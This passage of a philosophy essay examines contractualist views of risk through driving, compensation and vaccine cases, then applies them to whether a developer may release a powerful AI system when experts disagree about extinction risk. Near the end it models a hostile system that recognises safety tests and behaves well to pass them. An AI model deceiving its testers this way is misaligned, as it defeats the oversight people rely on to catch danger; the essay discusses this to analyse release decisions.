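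The same trouble arises without any risk, and Wu shows this with an example. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh one life and 20 fingers outweigh one arm, but that no number of fingers outweighs a life. You know that you will face these choices:

| | Option one | Option two | Limited aggregation chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
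| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday evening you have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. Choosing option one each day would have saved twice as many of each. Wu again responds by rejecting the principles that extend verdicts on single choices to a series of choices. But a critic could equally say that a theory should not lead someone who foresees all three choices to save half as many people as she could. The example comes from an earlier paper by Horton, who posed a separate dilemma for limited aggregation. One side of that dilemma is that merging several losing groups can make them the winners. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* denies that the dilemma is fatal.

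Norcross (1998) relies on comparisons instead of sequences. He argues that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since five of them can be expected to die, and that their each running this risk is better than their each having a headache for a day. So if "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million headaches. On Francis's view, the first two comparisons are true and the conclusion is false. As in his reply to Steuwer about Ted, he accepts that the resulting preferences are cyclic.

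In *The relevance view*, Mann defends limited aggregation against Patrick Tomlin's charge that it violates plausible consistency constraints, and Mann (2026), a doctoral thesis, develops and defends the view further. Mann compares claims in pairs, as Voorhoeve does. But this method cannot settle the choice between Texas and New York until we decide whether to count a New Yorker's claim as 0.001 or as a possible loss of 10.

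### Who is Superman?

Like Mahtani's two patients, Francis's other problem case depends on how we describe people. A villain has infected a whole city with a virus that will kill Superman and do everyone else a harm slightly too small to be relevant to certain death. You can cure either Superman or everyone else. You know the inhabitants by their legal names, and you think Superman is equally likely to be Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. If you go by legal names, each of these two men has a 50 per cent chance of dying and a claim of 5, which is too weak to rule out the others' claims, so you cure everyone else. If you go by "Superman", he has a claim of 10 and you cure him.

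Francis proposes that our descriptions should match people's own assessments of their risks. Each person who thinks she is in danger should appear exactly once, with the claim she would assign to herself. His reason is that, under limited aggregation, we should see a choice through each person's eyes. In the large lottery, this rules out an entry for "the person who will lose", since every entrant puts her own risk at 1 in 100 million. He applies the rule only when everyone has the same information, so it doesn't settle the case of Superman, who knows who he is.

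Francis's rule has consequences that Steuwer would reject. Suppose the draw kills whoever carries a certain gene, and nobody knows who that is. For Steuwer, the carrier's claim is 10, and no number of broken fingers counts against it. By Francis's rule, nobody has more than Bill's tiny claim, so you should prevent the broken fingers and let the carrier die. Francis would have to say the same even if a laboratory had the carrier's name in a sealed envelope that nobody could open in time.

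Walen also distinguishes cases in which nobody can tell who will be harmed from cases in which only the decision-maker cannot tell. His condition for judging by prospects, that people's claims align, is not met here because the Texans' claims conflict with the New Yorkers'.

Francis notes that one could also adapt Walen's "weak aggregation" so that every claim counts but small claims lose strength faster than in proportion to their size. No claim would then have to pass a test of relevance, and how much a small risk counts would be a matter of degree. If strength were proportional to size, each New Yorker's claim would be worth a ten-thousandth of a Texan's, and the eight million claims together would match those of 800 Texans. If each were worth less than an eighty-thousandth, they would match fewer than a hundred, so the Texans could still win. Raising the size of each claim to the power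 1.23 would be enough, but we can't tell from the case itself whether 1.23 is too steep.

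## Careful and reckless drivers: whether the outcome changes the wrong

A government choosing between Texas and New York doesn't know who will die. People judging a driver after a fatal accident know who died, which the driver could not have known beforehand. Suppose four people drive through the same village on different afternoons. Two keep to the speed limit and watch the road, and two drive at twice the limit while reading messages on their phones. One careful driver and one reckless driver get home without hitting anyone. The other two each kill a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The two careful drivers behaved identically, as did the two reckless ones, and the only difference within each pair is whether a child ran out.

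Suppose a careful drive gives each child on the street a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed, and a reckless drive 1 in 10,000. If death again counts as a loss of 10 points, a child's discounted complaint is 0.000001 against the careful drive and 0.001 against the reckless one. If the trip is worth 0.0001 points to the driver and arriving a few minutes sooner is worth another 0.00001, he may make the trip but may not speed. These figures are the same whether or not a child runs into the road, so the ex ante contractualist judges a reckless driver who hits a child the same as one who doesn't, and likewise for careful drivers.

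Ex post contractualists also judge the drivers in each pair alike, since they too go by what was to be expected. If a reckless drive has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, the worst-off person's discounted complaint is 0.01 even if the driver gets home safely. Anyone who thinks the reckless driver who kills has acted more wrongly must therefore appeal to what actually happened, which neither view uses to decide whether an act is permissible.

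### Wronging someone without hurting her

Rahul Kumar argued in the article *Risking and Wronging* that a person can wrong someone he never harms. He summarises the argument in *Risking Future Generations* (2018) with an example. You are teaching your young daughter to ride a bicycle when a car tears down the street and is gone before either of you can react. Neither of you is hurt, but Kumar thinks the driver wronged you both.

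Kumar starts from Scanlon's idea that you wrong a person when you govern yourself in a way that ignores her standing as someone to whom you owe justification. To respect that standing, a driver must follow principles that no one could reasonably reject. A principle permits or forbids a type of conduct for everybody, and nobody can say in advance who will be on the pavement, so Kumar assesses it from general standpoints, such as that of a pedestrian on a residential street. A pedestrian has a strong reason not to want a car to hit her, and Kumar discounts that reason by the likelihood that a car will hit someone in her position. A driver who exposes her to more risk than the resulting principle allows wrongs her whether or not he hits her, though hitting her may affect what he owes her afterwards.

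Kumar adds that later discoveries don't change how risky an act was. Suppose doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may carry a mutation associated with severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. In Kumar's view they were lucky but still put the child at risk, because risk depends on the evidence they had when they decided. Likewise, the reckless driver can't defend himself by pointing out that the road turned out to be clear.

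In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek comes to a similar conclusion by asking the more basic question of why exposing someone to a risk needs any justification. According to a review of his argument in the online legal journal Jotwell (2013), a drunk driver who gets home safely still did something wrong. Someone he nearly hit could truthfully tell him so, even though she was not injured. This counts against the common suspicion that moral judgements about risk are really indirect judgements about harm.

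One could explain this by saying that the near miss itself harmed her. But *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* points out that a claimant in tort (the law of civil wrongs) can get compensation only for a foreseeable loss or harm, so if every risk were a harm, many more actions would call for compensation. Kumar avoids this problem because, on his account, the driver can wrong the pedestrian without making her worse off.

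### What the child's parents can add

Kumar's account seems right about the near miss, but it is harder to accept when someone dies. Suppose the reckless driver passes forty people on the pavement before he hits the child, and each of them faced the same risk as she did. On Kumar's account, the driver wronged all forty-one equally. Her parents could reasonably say that the other forty can complain only about what might have happened to them.

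Suikkanen recognises objections to both harm and risk, which allows for their answer, because the man at the bus stop has only the objection to risk and the child has both. But if the objection to a risk is proportional to its size, the driver's recklessness adds almost nothing to the complaint once somebody is dead. Even if a point of risk counts five times as much as a point of harm, the child killed by the reckless driver has a complaint of 10 + 5 × 0.001 = 10.005, and the child killed by the careful driver has a complaint of 10.000005. Yet hardly anyone thinks the two sets of parents have nearly the same grievance.

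Suikkanen could reply that we should measure the risk of living under a principle that lets everybody drive recklessly. If such a principle gave each child a 1 in 10 chance of dying on the road, the complaint would rise to 15. That is a better result, but the parents will probably also mention that the driver thought his messages mattered more than their daughter's safety, and this measure still leaves that out.

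A view on which only the death mattered would do worse, because it would treat the careful driver who killed someone the same as the reckless driver who did. *Risky Killing* (2017) defends the claim that risks count against an act even when the act violates somebody's rights. If so, the danger the reckless driver created makes his act worse even after we know that he killed someone.

Perhaps the most plausible position separates how wrong the driving was from how seriously the driver wronged a particular person. The two reckless drivers broke the same principle to the same degree, but one wronged a child far more seriously than the other wronged anybody. Kumar's theory gives some support for this. He accepts that the reasons for a rule against speeding are people's reasons for not wanting to be hurt or killed, so the child, unlike the man at the bus stop, lost exactly what the rule was there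 to protect.

Kumar can reply that the driver had broken the rule completely before the child appeared, just as a bank clerk who leaves the vault open fails in his duty equally badly on nights when no thief comes. The parents' greater claim would then concern what the driver must now do for them. This accounts for money and perhaps an apology, but less convincingly for resentment. The parents seem entitled to resent the driver more than the man at the bus stop does, and it would be strange to tell them that they had suffered the same wrong as he had but a larger loss.

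On Kumar's account, the number of people a driver hits is irrelevant, but the number he wrongs still depends partly on chance. Suppose the reckless driver had come through an hour later, when everybody was indoors. He would have had the same evidence about who might be in the road and would have broken the same principle, but there would have been no one on the street for him to wrong. Kumar can accept this role for chance, since the driver's conduct was impermissible either way, but then he can't object to the parents' view simply because it lets chance affect how seriously a driver wrongs people.

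Corey Katz disputes Kumar's reliance on standpoints in a debate about policies that affect which people will exist. Katz thinks that if you wrong a particular person by treating her in a way you can't justify to her, we should consider the reasons of the actual people involved. In the driving case, we would consider the child's own reasons, but this would not by itself settle whether to consider them as they stood when the driver set off or after the car hit her.

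### Blame, punishment and damages

People treat the two reckless drivers differently. In 2022 Parliament raised the maximum sentence for causing death by dangerous driving in England and Wales from fourteen years to life. The maximum for dangerous driving that hurt nobody was two years.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams discussed this kind of difference in two essays, both called "Moral Luck", which grew out of a 1976 symposium. Nagel's example is a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. If no pedestrian is there, other people will reproach him much less than if he kills someone, and he will reproach himself less too, although he was equally reckless. Nagel thought this difference conflicts with the conviction that we can judge people only for what is under their control. He thought we could give up neither the conviction nor the practice of judging people by results, and he doubted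 that the problem has a solution.

Michael Zimmerman has since argued that the driver who kills is to blame for a death as well as for his driving, but deserves no more criticism as a person than the lucky driver. His view fits Kumar's account well. It also makes the difference in sentencing hard to defend unless the law has some other purpose, such as expressing the community's grief or saving the cost of tracking down every dangerous driver.

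Damages are easier to explain. Someone has to bear the cost of an injury, and a careless driver is the obvious person to pay. Without an injury, there is no such cost. According to Jotwell, Oberdiek recognises that even if an act of risking is wrong, it may not deserve condemnation or lead to liability, since it may be justified or excused, and private law ignores many moral wrongs. A careless driver who injures no one can therefore have wronged a pedestrian who has no legal claim against him.

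| | Was the driving wrong? | Whom did the driver wrong, on Kumar's account? | Does he owe damages where the law requires fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, nobody hurt | No | Nobody | No |
| Careful, child killed | No | Nobody | No |
| Reckless, nobody hurt | Yes | Everyone he endangered | No |
| Reckless, child killed | Yes | Everyone he endangered | Yes |

Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which nobody else feels, not even a passenger in his cab. His friends will rightly try to console him by telling him that it was not his fault, but they would think less of him if he accepted this too readily. Agent-regret doesn't imply that he did wrong. It may explain why he ought to visit the child's parents, when a careful driver who hit nobody has no reason to.

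### "It was in her interest beforehand"

He can't tell them what Frick's authorities could say about Vaccine 2, that they acted in the child's own best interest, because he was on his way to buy paint and his trip did nothing for her. But a transport minister could say that allowing people to drive carefully was in the child's interest. Suppose her chance of dying under a careful driver's wheels before adulthood was 1 in 50,000, an expected loss of 0.0002 points. Motor vehicles brought her food and her midwife and took her parents to work. If life without motor vehicles would have been half a point worse for her, her benefit from the permission to drive was 2,500 times her expected loss.

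The minister can also appeal to the parents' own conduct. They probably drive past other people's children every day and would have objected if somebody had tried to take their car away. If they reject the principle now, they do so for a reason that any other bereaved family could have given them earlier, and that reason would not have made them stop driving. Fried made a similar point about the swimmer who agrees to a lifeguard's policy and withdraws her agreement when it goes against her. The driver also did exactly what the parents would have asked of him that morning, when they too knew only the odds. This answer is cold but truthful, and it is hard to say what else the driver ought to have done.

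Francis suggests a way to resist this kind of argument in the case of vaccines. We can predict that we will later see that some vaccinated children would have been better off without the vaccine. So one might reasonably hold that children's actual interests matter more, morally, than the interests they seemed to have before anyone knew the outcome. Francis doesn't insist on this, and finds the objection to the ex post view persuasive.

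The suggestion is stronger against the minister than against the driver. Nobody could expect the driver to act on the child's actual interest, because he had no way of knowing that she would run out. Likewise, we don't think a doctor fails a patient if he gives her the right drug and she dies of an unforeseeable reaction. But the minister knew that careful driving would kill some children, and so would be against the actual interests of those children, whoever they were. Because he can't say that the deaths were unforeseeable, he has to argue that a good prospect is enough, which is what the parents dispute.

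Other victims did not stand to gain from the activity that harmed them. Endörfer borrows from Kumar the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a busy flight path. A piece of an aircraft falls on him, and he loses an arm. Air travel was not in Jeb's interest even before the accident, so the ex ante contractualist can give him only the answer she gave the parents of the Amish child on the delivery route, that other people had more to lose. Kumar thinks this answer isn't quite enough, and that a principle permitting flying should also require due care and give anyone harmed by flying a claim to compensation.

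### Paying for Jeb's arm

Endörfer examines whether contractualists are entitled to that last requirement. He uses "compensation" for whatever we owe people harmed by a risky practice, whether or not anyone has wronged them. In the standard definition, which comes from Robert Nozick, full compensation leaves a person no worse off than he would otherwise have been.

If the authorities have taken every precaution they can, they can ban flying, permit it without compensation, or permit it with compensation for people under the flight paths. Both kinds of contractualist can choose compensation. An ex ante contractualist will say that it improves Jeb's prospect, so he can reasonably reject a rule without it. An ex post contractualist will say that it reduces the burden on whoever is hurt. Endörfer credits Yunmeng Cai with the principle that a society may impose such a risk only if it guarantees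 victims enough compensation to reduce their harm by a reasonable amount.

The two views differ on what form the payment should take. In Endörfer's example, ten million people under flight paths each have a 1 in a million lifetime chance of an injury like Jeb's, and $500,000 would fully make up for it. One scheme pays $500,000 only to those who are hurt. Another pays everybody under the flight paths 50 cents now and nothing later. Each person's expected payment is 50 cents under both schemes, so someone who cares only about expected money has no reason beforehand to prefer either. If the upfront payment rises to a dollar, she will prefer it. The ex ante contractualist must then tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already had his dollar. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

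Endörfer considers several replies. Cai argues that guaranteed compensation relieves people's fear of becoming victims. Endörfer answers that few people dread a risk this small, and that a slightly larger payment would make up for any fear. Another reply is that most people are cautious about large losses and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough sum, such as $10,000 for everybody, would persuade them too. If the critic objects to the expense, Endörfer says that the total cost doesn't matter to a contractualist as long as each contributor's share is small. If the critic proposes paying the 50 cents and the $500,000, he says that a dollar in cash has the same expected value, so a risk-neutral person would have no reason to object to it.

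These answers work only if we consider the objections separately. Suppose two schemes cost the same. One gives each person under the flight paths $10,000 in cash and nothing more if she is hurt. The other gives her $9,999.50 in cash and another $500,000 if she is hurt. Any normally cautious person would choose the second, since she gives up only 50 cents for the guarantee. The same is true at any budget above 50 cents a person, so she always has a complaint against a scheme that pays only cash. The complaint is tiny, but nobody has a complaint against the guarantee, because the travellers pay the same amount either way. The ex ante contractualist can reach this result without adding up anybody's costs. The occasional gambler who would rather have the 50 cents doesn't affect it, because contractualists consider what people in a given position normally want.

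Parr and Williams may have this kind of answer in mind in *Fair insurance*, where they propose using insurance to develop contractualist thinking about risk. They give insurance against misfortune an essential but limited role in deciding how to distribute resources. On such an approach, one could ask what cover Jeb would have bought at a fair price, and it is hard to believe he would have bought none.

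Endörfer could reply that the argument gives too slight a reason for paying Jeb. If checking claims were expensive, so that the guarantee cost $50 per person instead of 50 cents, most people would take the cash, and the ex ante contractualist would again leave Jeb with nothing more. Many people would think we still owed him help, because he would still be a farmer with one arm.

The ex ante contractualist can also answer by treating whether to help Jeb as a new decision. By then his loss is certain and we know his name, so his complaint against being refused is about 2 points on the scale used for a paralysed leg. If 100 million travellers shared the $500,000, each would pay half a cent. If we compare prospects at that moment, they must pay.

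Endörfer treats this answer as a duty to aid and thinks it leads to a dilemma. If the duty only requires people to stop the bleeding and drive Jeb to hospital, it is still callous. If it is as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists can also rely on it to permit air travel, and the ex ante view loses its advantage of being less restrictive.

The ex ante contractualist can accept the generous version without losing much. Her main objection to the ex post view was that it would stop ordinary activities that occasionally kill people, and aid can't help the dead. The duty to aid doesn't explain why Jeb's claim is against air travellers in particular, since a farmer who lost his arm to lightning would have the same claim to aid. Yet most people would probably think Jeb can ask something more of those whose holidays led to the loss of his arm.

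Endörfer's view explains this easily. On the ex post view, somebody in Jeb's position can reject flying unless the travellers compensate him for his loss. Once they do, the people who would lose their flights have the strongest remaining complaint, so flying is permissible. The ex post view is therefore less restrictive than critics such as Ashford supposed, at least for injuries that money can repair. But compensation can't make every risk permissible. Endörfer imagines a rule that would let people aim a revolver with five rounds in its six chambers at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger and pay for any damage. However generous the payment, both kinds of contractualist can reject this rule because of the way it treats the stranger. For the same reason, a rich man can't acquire a right to speed through the village by promising to compensate anyone he hits.

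Endörfer accepts that death can't be compensated. If Jeb had died, the ex post contractualist would again have to support a ban on flying, unless the ban did comparable harm to more people. Endörfer is prepared to conclude that perhaps we should not route aircraft over homes or adopt speed limits that are almost certain to kill people. So his argument works well for a child whom the careful driver injures, but it helps the parents of a child the driver kills no more than the ex ante view does, unless they want a ban.

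The remaining question is who should pay for injuries that are nobody's fault. In most countries, a child injured by the careful driver would get nothing under the law of negligence, because the driver did nothing wrong. Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, points out that many common risks, which theories of social insurance usually treat as facts of life, are by-products of institutions a society has chosen, such as a transport system built around cars. Cai (2023), in *Risk and justice*, adds that exposing people to risk sets back their interest in autonomy. Cai therefore argues that everyone who benefits from these risks should compensate the victims through social insurance.

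New Zealand has had a scheme of this kind since 1974. It covers accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return injured people generally cannot sue for damages. Motorists contribute through charges on petrol and vehicle licences, so a careful driver who has injured a child pays at the same rates as one who has never hit anybody.

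## Releasing a powerful AI system when experts disagree about the danger

No insurance can cover an accident that kills everybody, because nobody would be left to pay or to claim. Some people who build artificial intelligence think their industry could cause such an accident. They fear that a system far more capable than humans will pursue goals its makers never intended, and that nobody will be able to stop it. Other informed people think this is very unlikely. A developer with a finished system has to decide whether to release it while they disagree.

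In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, written as OpenAI prepared to release its model GPT-5, Häggström (2025) compares the decision to release such a system with a taxi ride. You are travelling with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had even more reason for restraint than the driver, because far more lives were at stake, nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he would put at risk.

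### What people in the field estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

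The researchers answered in December 2024, so these opinions are nearly two years old. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks people at the leading companies are probably under-represented. A critic in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the group framed its question in the previous round. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group randomly assigns different wordings to check for such effects, and that all three produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. This is some reassurance that the wording didn't distort the answers much, but it doesn't show whether the people who replied were representative.

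Forecasters who answered a narrower question gave lower figures. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. These experts presumably think extinction is even less likely, since most catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would not kill everyone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a lower threshold, counting a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause harm on that scale between 2025 and 2030.

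Some people inside the companies are more worried. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 per cent and calls that absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* took Nanda's and Irving's figures from a series of interviews whose makers admit that their sample is not representative. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). All of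 these are personal opinions, not the employers' estimates.

Some experts doubt that such numbers mean much. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, complains that nobody can prove or disprove the predictions. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University adds that making a lethal virus takes many delicate steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin the result.

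The developer needs to know the chance that releasing this particular system will kill everyone, and none of these figures measures that. The researchers surveyed were estimating the effect of all future AI, and many were presumably thinking partly of outcomes in which people survive but no longer hold power. If their 10 per cent were all extinction risk, spread equally over a hundred releases, each release would carry a risk of only about 0.1 per cent.

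### An example in which the number decides

Suppose the rest of life rates 9.8 for everyone now alive if the new system is not released, and 10 if it is released and is not hostile. If it is hostile, it kills everyone, and the rest of life rates 0. If the chance of that is *p*, each person's expected rating after release is 10 × (1 − *p*).

| Chance that the release kills everyone | Expected rating with release | Rating without | Better prospect |
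|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9.99999 | 9.8 | Release |
| 1 per cent | 9.9 | 9.8 | Release |
| 2 per cent | 9.8 | 9.8 | Equal |
| 5 per cent | 9.5 | 9.8 | Withhold |
| 10 per cent | 9 | 9.8 | Withhold |

If the risk is 1 per cent, releasing the system gives every human being a better prospect, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires the developer to release it, but at 5 per cent release gives everyone a worse prospect and the principle forbids it. Two people who accept the same ethical theory and the same ratings will therefore disagree about release if one believes the risk is 1 per cent and the other believes it is 5 per cent.

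Small changes can move someone from one figure to the other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the chance of disaster by asking how humanity might avoid it. A scientific barrier may keep AI from becoming dangerous, or governments may ban the research. If neither happens, the systems may have goals that leave people unharmed, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so one estimates the chance that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies these chances. Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in these ways of surviving.

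A developer could adapt the method to a single release. If each of four safeguards has a 60 per cent chance of working when the others have failed, the risk is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent, and the developer should withhold the system. If each has a 70 per cent chance, the risk is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent, and the developer should release it. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether 60 or 70 per cent is right.

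### Whose estimate counts

Frick takes the probabilities in a person's prospect to measure uncertainty. In his vaccine example, everyone has the same evidence and draws the same conclusion from it, so he doesn't have to ask whose uncertainty it is. With AI we can't avoid the question, because experts disagree about the danger.

A developer can only act on what it believes about the danger, but its confidence doesn't weaken the complaints of the people it puts at risk, just as a driver's confidence in his own skill doesn't weaken the complaint of a pedestrian he endangers. The developer also stands to earn a great deal from a low estimate. The problem is worse when several developers can each release a dangerous system. Suppose ten of them study the risk honestly and independently, and each has a 1 in 5 chance of badly underestimating it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰,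 or 89 per cent, and one is enough to put everyone in danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. A principle that let every developer rely on its own estimate would let the most optimistic company decide for all of humanity, and someone could reasonably reject that.

We might look instead at what the exposed person believes, since it is her life. AI researchers' estimates of the danger in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5 per cent before a talk on the danger, against 16.2 per cent for the researchers. A person certain of doom would have a complaint of 9.8 against the release, and nobody has a complaint of more than 0.2 against withholding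 it. Because contractualists compare complaints one at a time, this one person could stop the release. Likewise, someone certain that a vaccine would kill her could stop Frick's authorities from using it.

A child who has never heard of AI assigns no probability to anything it might do, but it would be just as absurd to conclude that she has no complaint about being put in danger. Contractualists avoid both results if they work with standpoints, as Endörfer says they do, and ask what anyone in the exposed position has reason to fear.

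That suggests using the probability the evidence supports, as Kumar does for the couple who ignore medical advice. The advantages are that the figure is the same for the developer, the critic and the child, and that anyone can challenge it with better evidence. But it is not obvious that the evidence supports any particular figure, since the researchers who disagree have mostly read the same papers. Asking language models doesn't settle the matter either. The 241 models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* clustered around that figure, but models learn from what people write, including what they write about such surveys, so their agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

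The developer also controls much of the evidence. If the relevant figure is whatever the existing evidence supports, a company could keep it low by not looking for dangers. As Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argued about Teresa, someone who could easily have learned the truth can't plead ignorance. A contractualist should therefore count the evidence the developer would have had after a reasonable search.

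Even a thorough search may not help much. Häggström objects that safety tests work only if the system isn't deceiving the testers, and that the tests need to find out, among other things, whether it would deceive them. Suppose the evidence before testing supports a 5 per cent chance that a system is hostile, and that a safe system always passes, while a hostile one recognises the test and behaves well nine times out of ten. After a pass, the chance that the system is hostile is 0.045 ÷ 0.995, or about 4.5 per cent. The risk has hardly changed, and in the example the developer still may not release the system.

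### When there is no number

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that "nobody knows how to estimate it." If so, a person's prospect should be described with a range of probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a well-known rule for such cases in 1989, which is to judge each option by its lowest expected value in the range. If the evidence allows anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the lowest expected value of release is 9, which is less than the 9.8 for withholding the system, so under this rule the developer should withhold it.

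This fits the thought that a person shouldn't have to accept a gamble merely because the odds might be good. Häggström similarly puts the burden on developers to show, before release, that the risk is small. But the rule is less cautious than it looks if withholding is dangerous too. Suppose a rival will otherwise release a similar system with the same benefits and a risk of anywhere up to 12 per cent, but will hold back if our developer goes first. The lowest value of waiting is then 8.8, and the rule favours release. Any company in a race can make this argument by pointing to a more careless competitor. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described its staff as understanding the stakes but "locked in a race to get there first".

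Someone could instead pool the estimates. Contractualists refuse to add up different people's interests, but opinions about a probability are evidence, so they can in principle average them. It is harder to decide which average to use. If nine experts put the risk of a release at 0.1 per cent and one puts it at 50, the median is 0.1 and the mean about 5. Using the mean would rule out the release because of one person's opinion, but the median would be the same if that person had said 0.2 per cent. Which is better depends on why the tenth expert disagrees, and we can't learn that from the number of experts on each side.

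### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Averaging may still be needed when everyone wants the release. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin showed that the ex ante Pareto principle can go wrong if each person judges by her own beliefs which option is better for her. Suppose Ann wants the system released because she thinks it will do away with most paid work, which she would love. Ben wants it released because he is sure it won't, and he would hate it if it did. Both vote yes, but if they agreed about what the system would do, one of them would vote no. Mongin called this spurious unanimity, because their disagreement about whether the system will end most paid work cancels out their disagreement about whether that would be good.

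In a 2004 paper, Gilboa, Schmeidler and Dov Samet gave the example of a duel. Two gentlemen want to fight because each is confident that he will win. They can't both be right, so their unanimity alone gives an onlooker no reason to let them fight.

A race to build powerful AI could resemble the duel. Suppose two countries can either sign a treaty to go slowly, which their citizens rate at 9, or race, which they rate at 10 if their country wins and 4 if it loses. If the citizens of each country think it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, everybody expects 9.4 from racing, and the principle requires the race. But racing is better than the treaty only for a country whose chance of winning is above 5 in 6, and the two chances can't add up to more than 1. So if the countries agreed on the probabilities, at least one of them should prefer the treaty. If they are evenly matched, each should expect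 7 from racing.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler concluded that society should defer to unanimous preferences only when people agree about the probabilities. They proved that, given some further assumptions, society's probability must then be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, which brings back the problem of choosing the weights.

There is a case for letting people act on beliefs we think are mistaken. Much share trading happens only because the buyer and seller have different expectations, and hardly anyone wants to forbid it. But traders risk mainly their own money. Contractualists have a further reason to be wary. A developer who thinks Ben is wrong about the system can't sincerely tell him that it acted in his best interest, as Frick's authorities could tell each child. It can say only that Ben thought the release was in his interest, which is a much weaker justification.

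The developer could still ask for consent, as the taxi driver did. Häggström thinks this is difficult because giving everyone a veto would block every large project, while without one some people would run the risk without having agreed to it. He cites Sven Ove Hansson's view that this no longer deserves to be called informed consent. He proposes collective consent through elections in which AI risk is the central issue and voters understand it. That would give a release political legitimacy, but it would not by itself satisfy a contractualist, since a majority can vote for a policy that someone in the minority could reasonably reject.

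### If the answer is already settled

All these proposals treat probability as a measure of somebody's uncertainty or of the evidence. Steuwer would use objective chances instead. His view may not allow any discounting when applied to AI, but this is an inference, since his examples concern gases, guns and roulette wheels, not computers.

Training fixes the numbers that determine how a model responds, so by the day of release it may already be settled whether the system would turn against people when it had the opportunity. If it would, everyone is doomed in Frick's sense, and each person's complaint is the full 9.8. If it wouldn't, nobody is in danger or has a complaint. There is no 5 per cent chance of harm in either case.

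In Steuwer's Dust case, the government knows that there is a victim, but the AI developer doesn't know whether its system has any. To decide what to do, the developer must estimate how likely it is that everyone is doomed, which again depends on the evidence. Steuwer accepts the standard rule that our confidence in an event should match its objective chance when we know that chance. We can't use the rule to set our confidence when the chance is either 0 or 1 and we don't know which.

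The outcome may not be settled at release. It may depend on what millions of users type and on the randomness most chatbots use in choosing their words, and Steuwer allows that an event can count as chancy at the scale on which people act. But a system with a stable hostile aim might reach the same end however those details turn out. A historical case also makes the objective view look doubtful. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström quotes their report, which found this unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". We now know that ignition was impossible, so its objective chance was always 0, and on the objective view nobody had any complaint about being exposed to that risk. Yet the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead, and it seems that everybody else was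 entitled to object to that.

### One in a million and 5 per cent

But if the evidence does fix the probability of disaster, the ex ante view and the ex post view with discounting agree when everyone will have the same benefit and either everyone or no one will die, as they did when a single fault could spoil every dose of Vaccine 2. On both views, the system in the example above should be released if the risk is one in a million and withheld if it is 5 per cent.

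They conflict with common sense when the system benefits some people much more than others. Suppose the system would do nothing for most people, whose lives rate 10 either way, but would discover a cure in time to save 1,000 known patients who will otherwise die.

| | Risk of 1 in a million | Risk of 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
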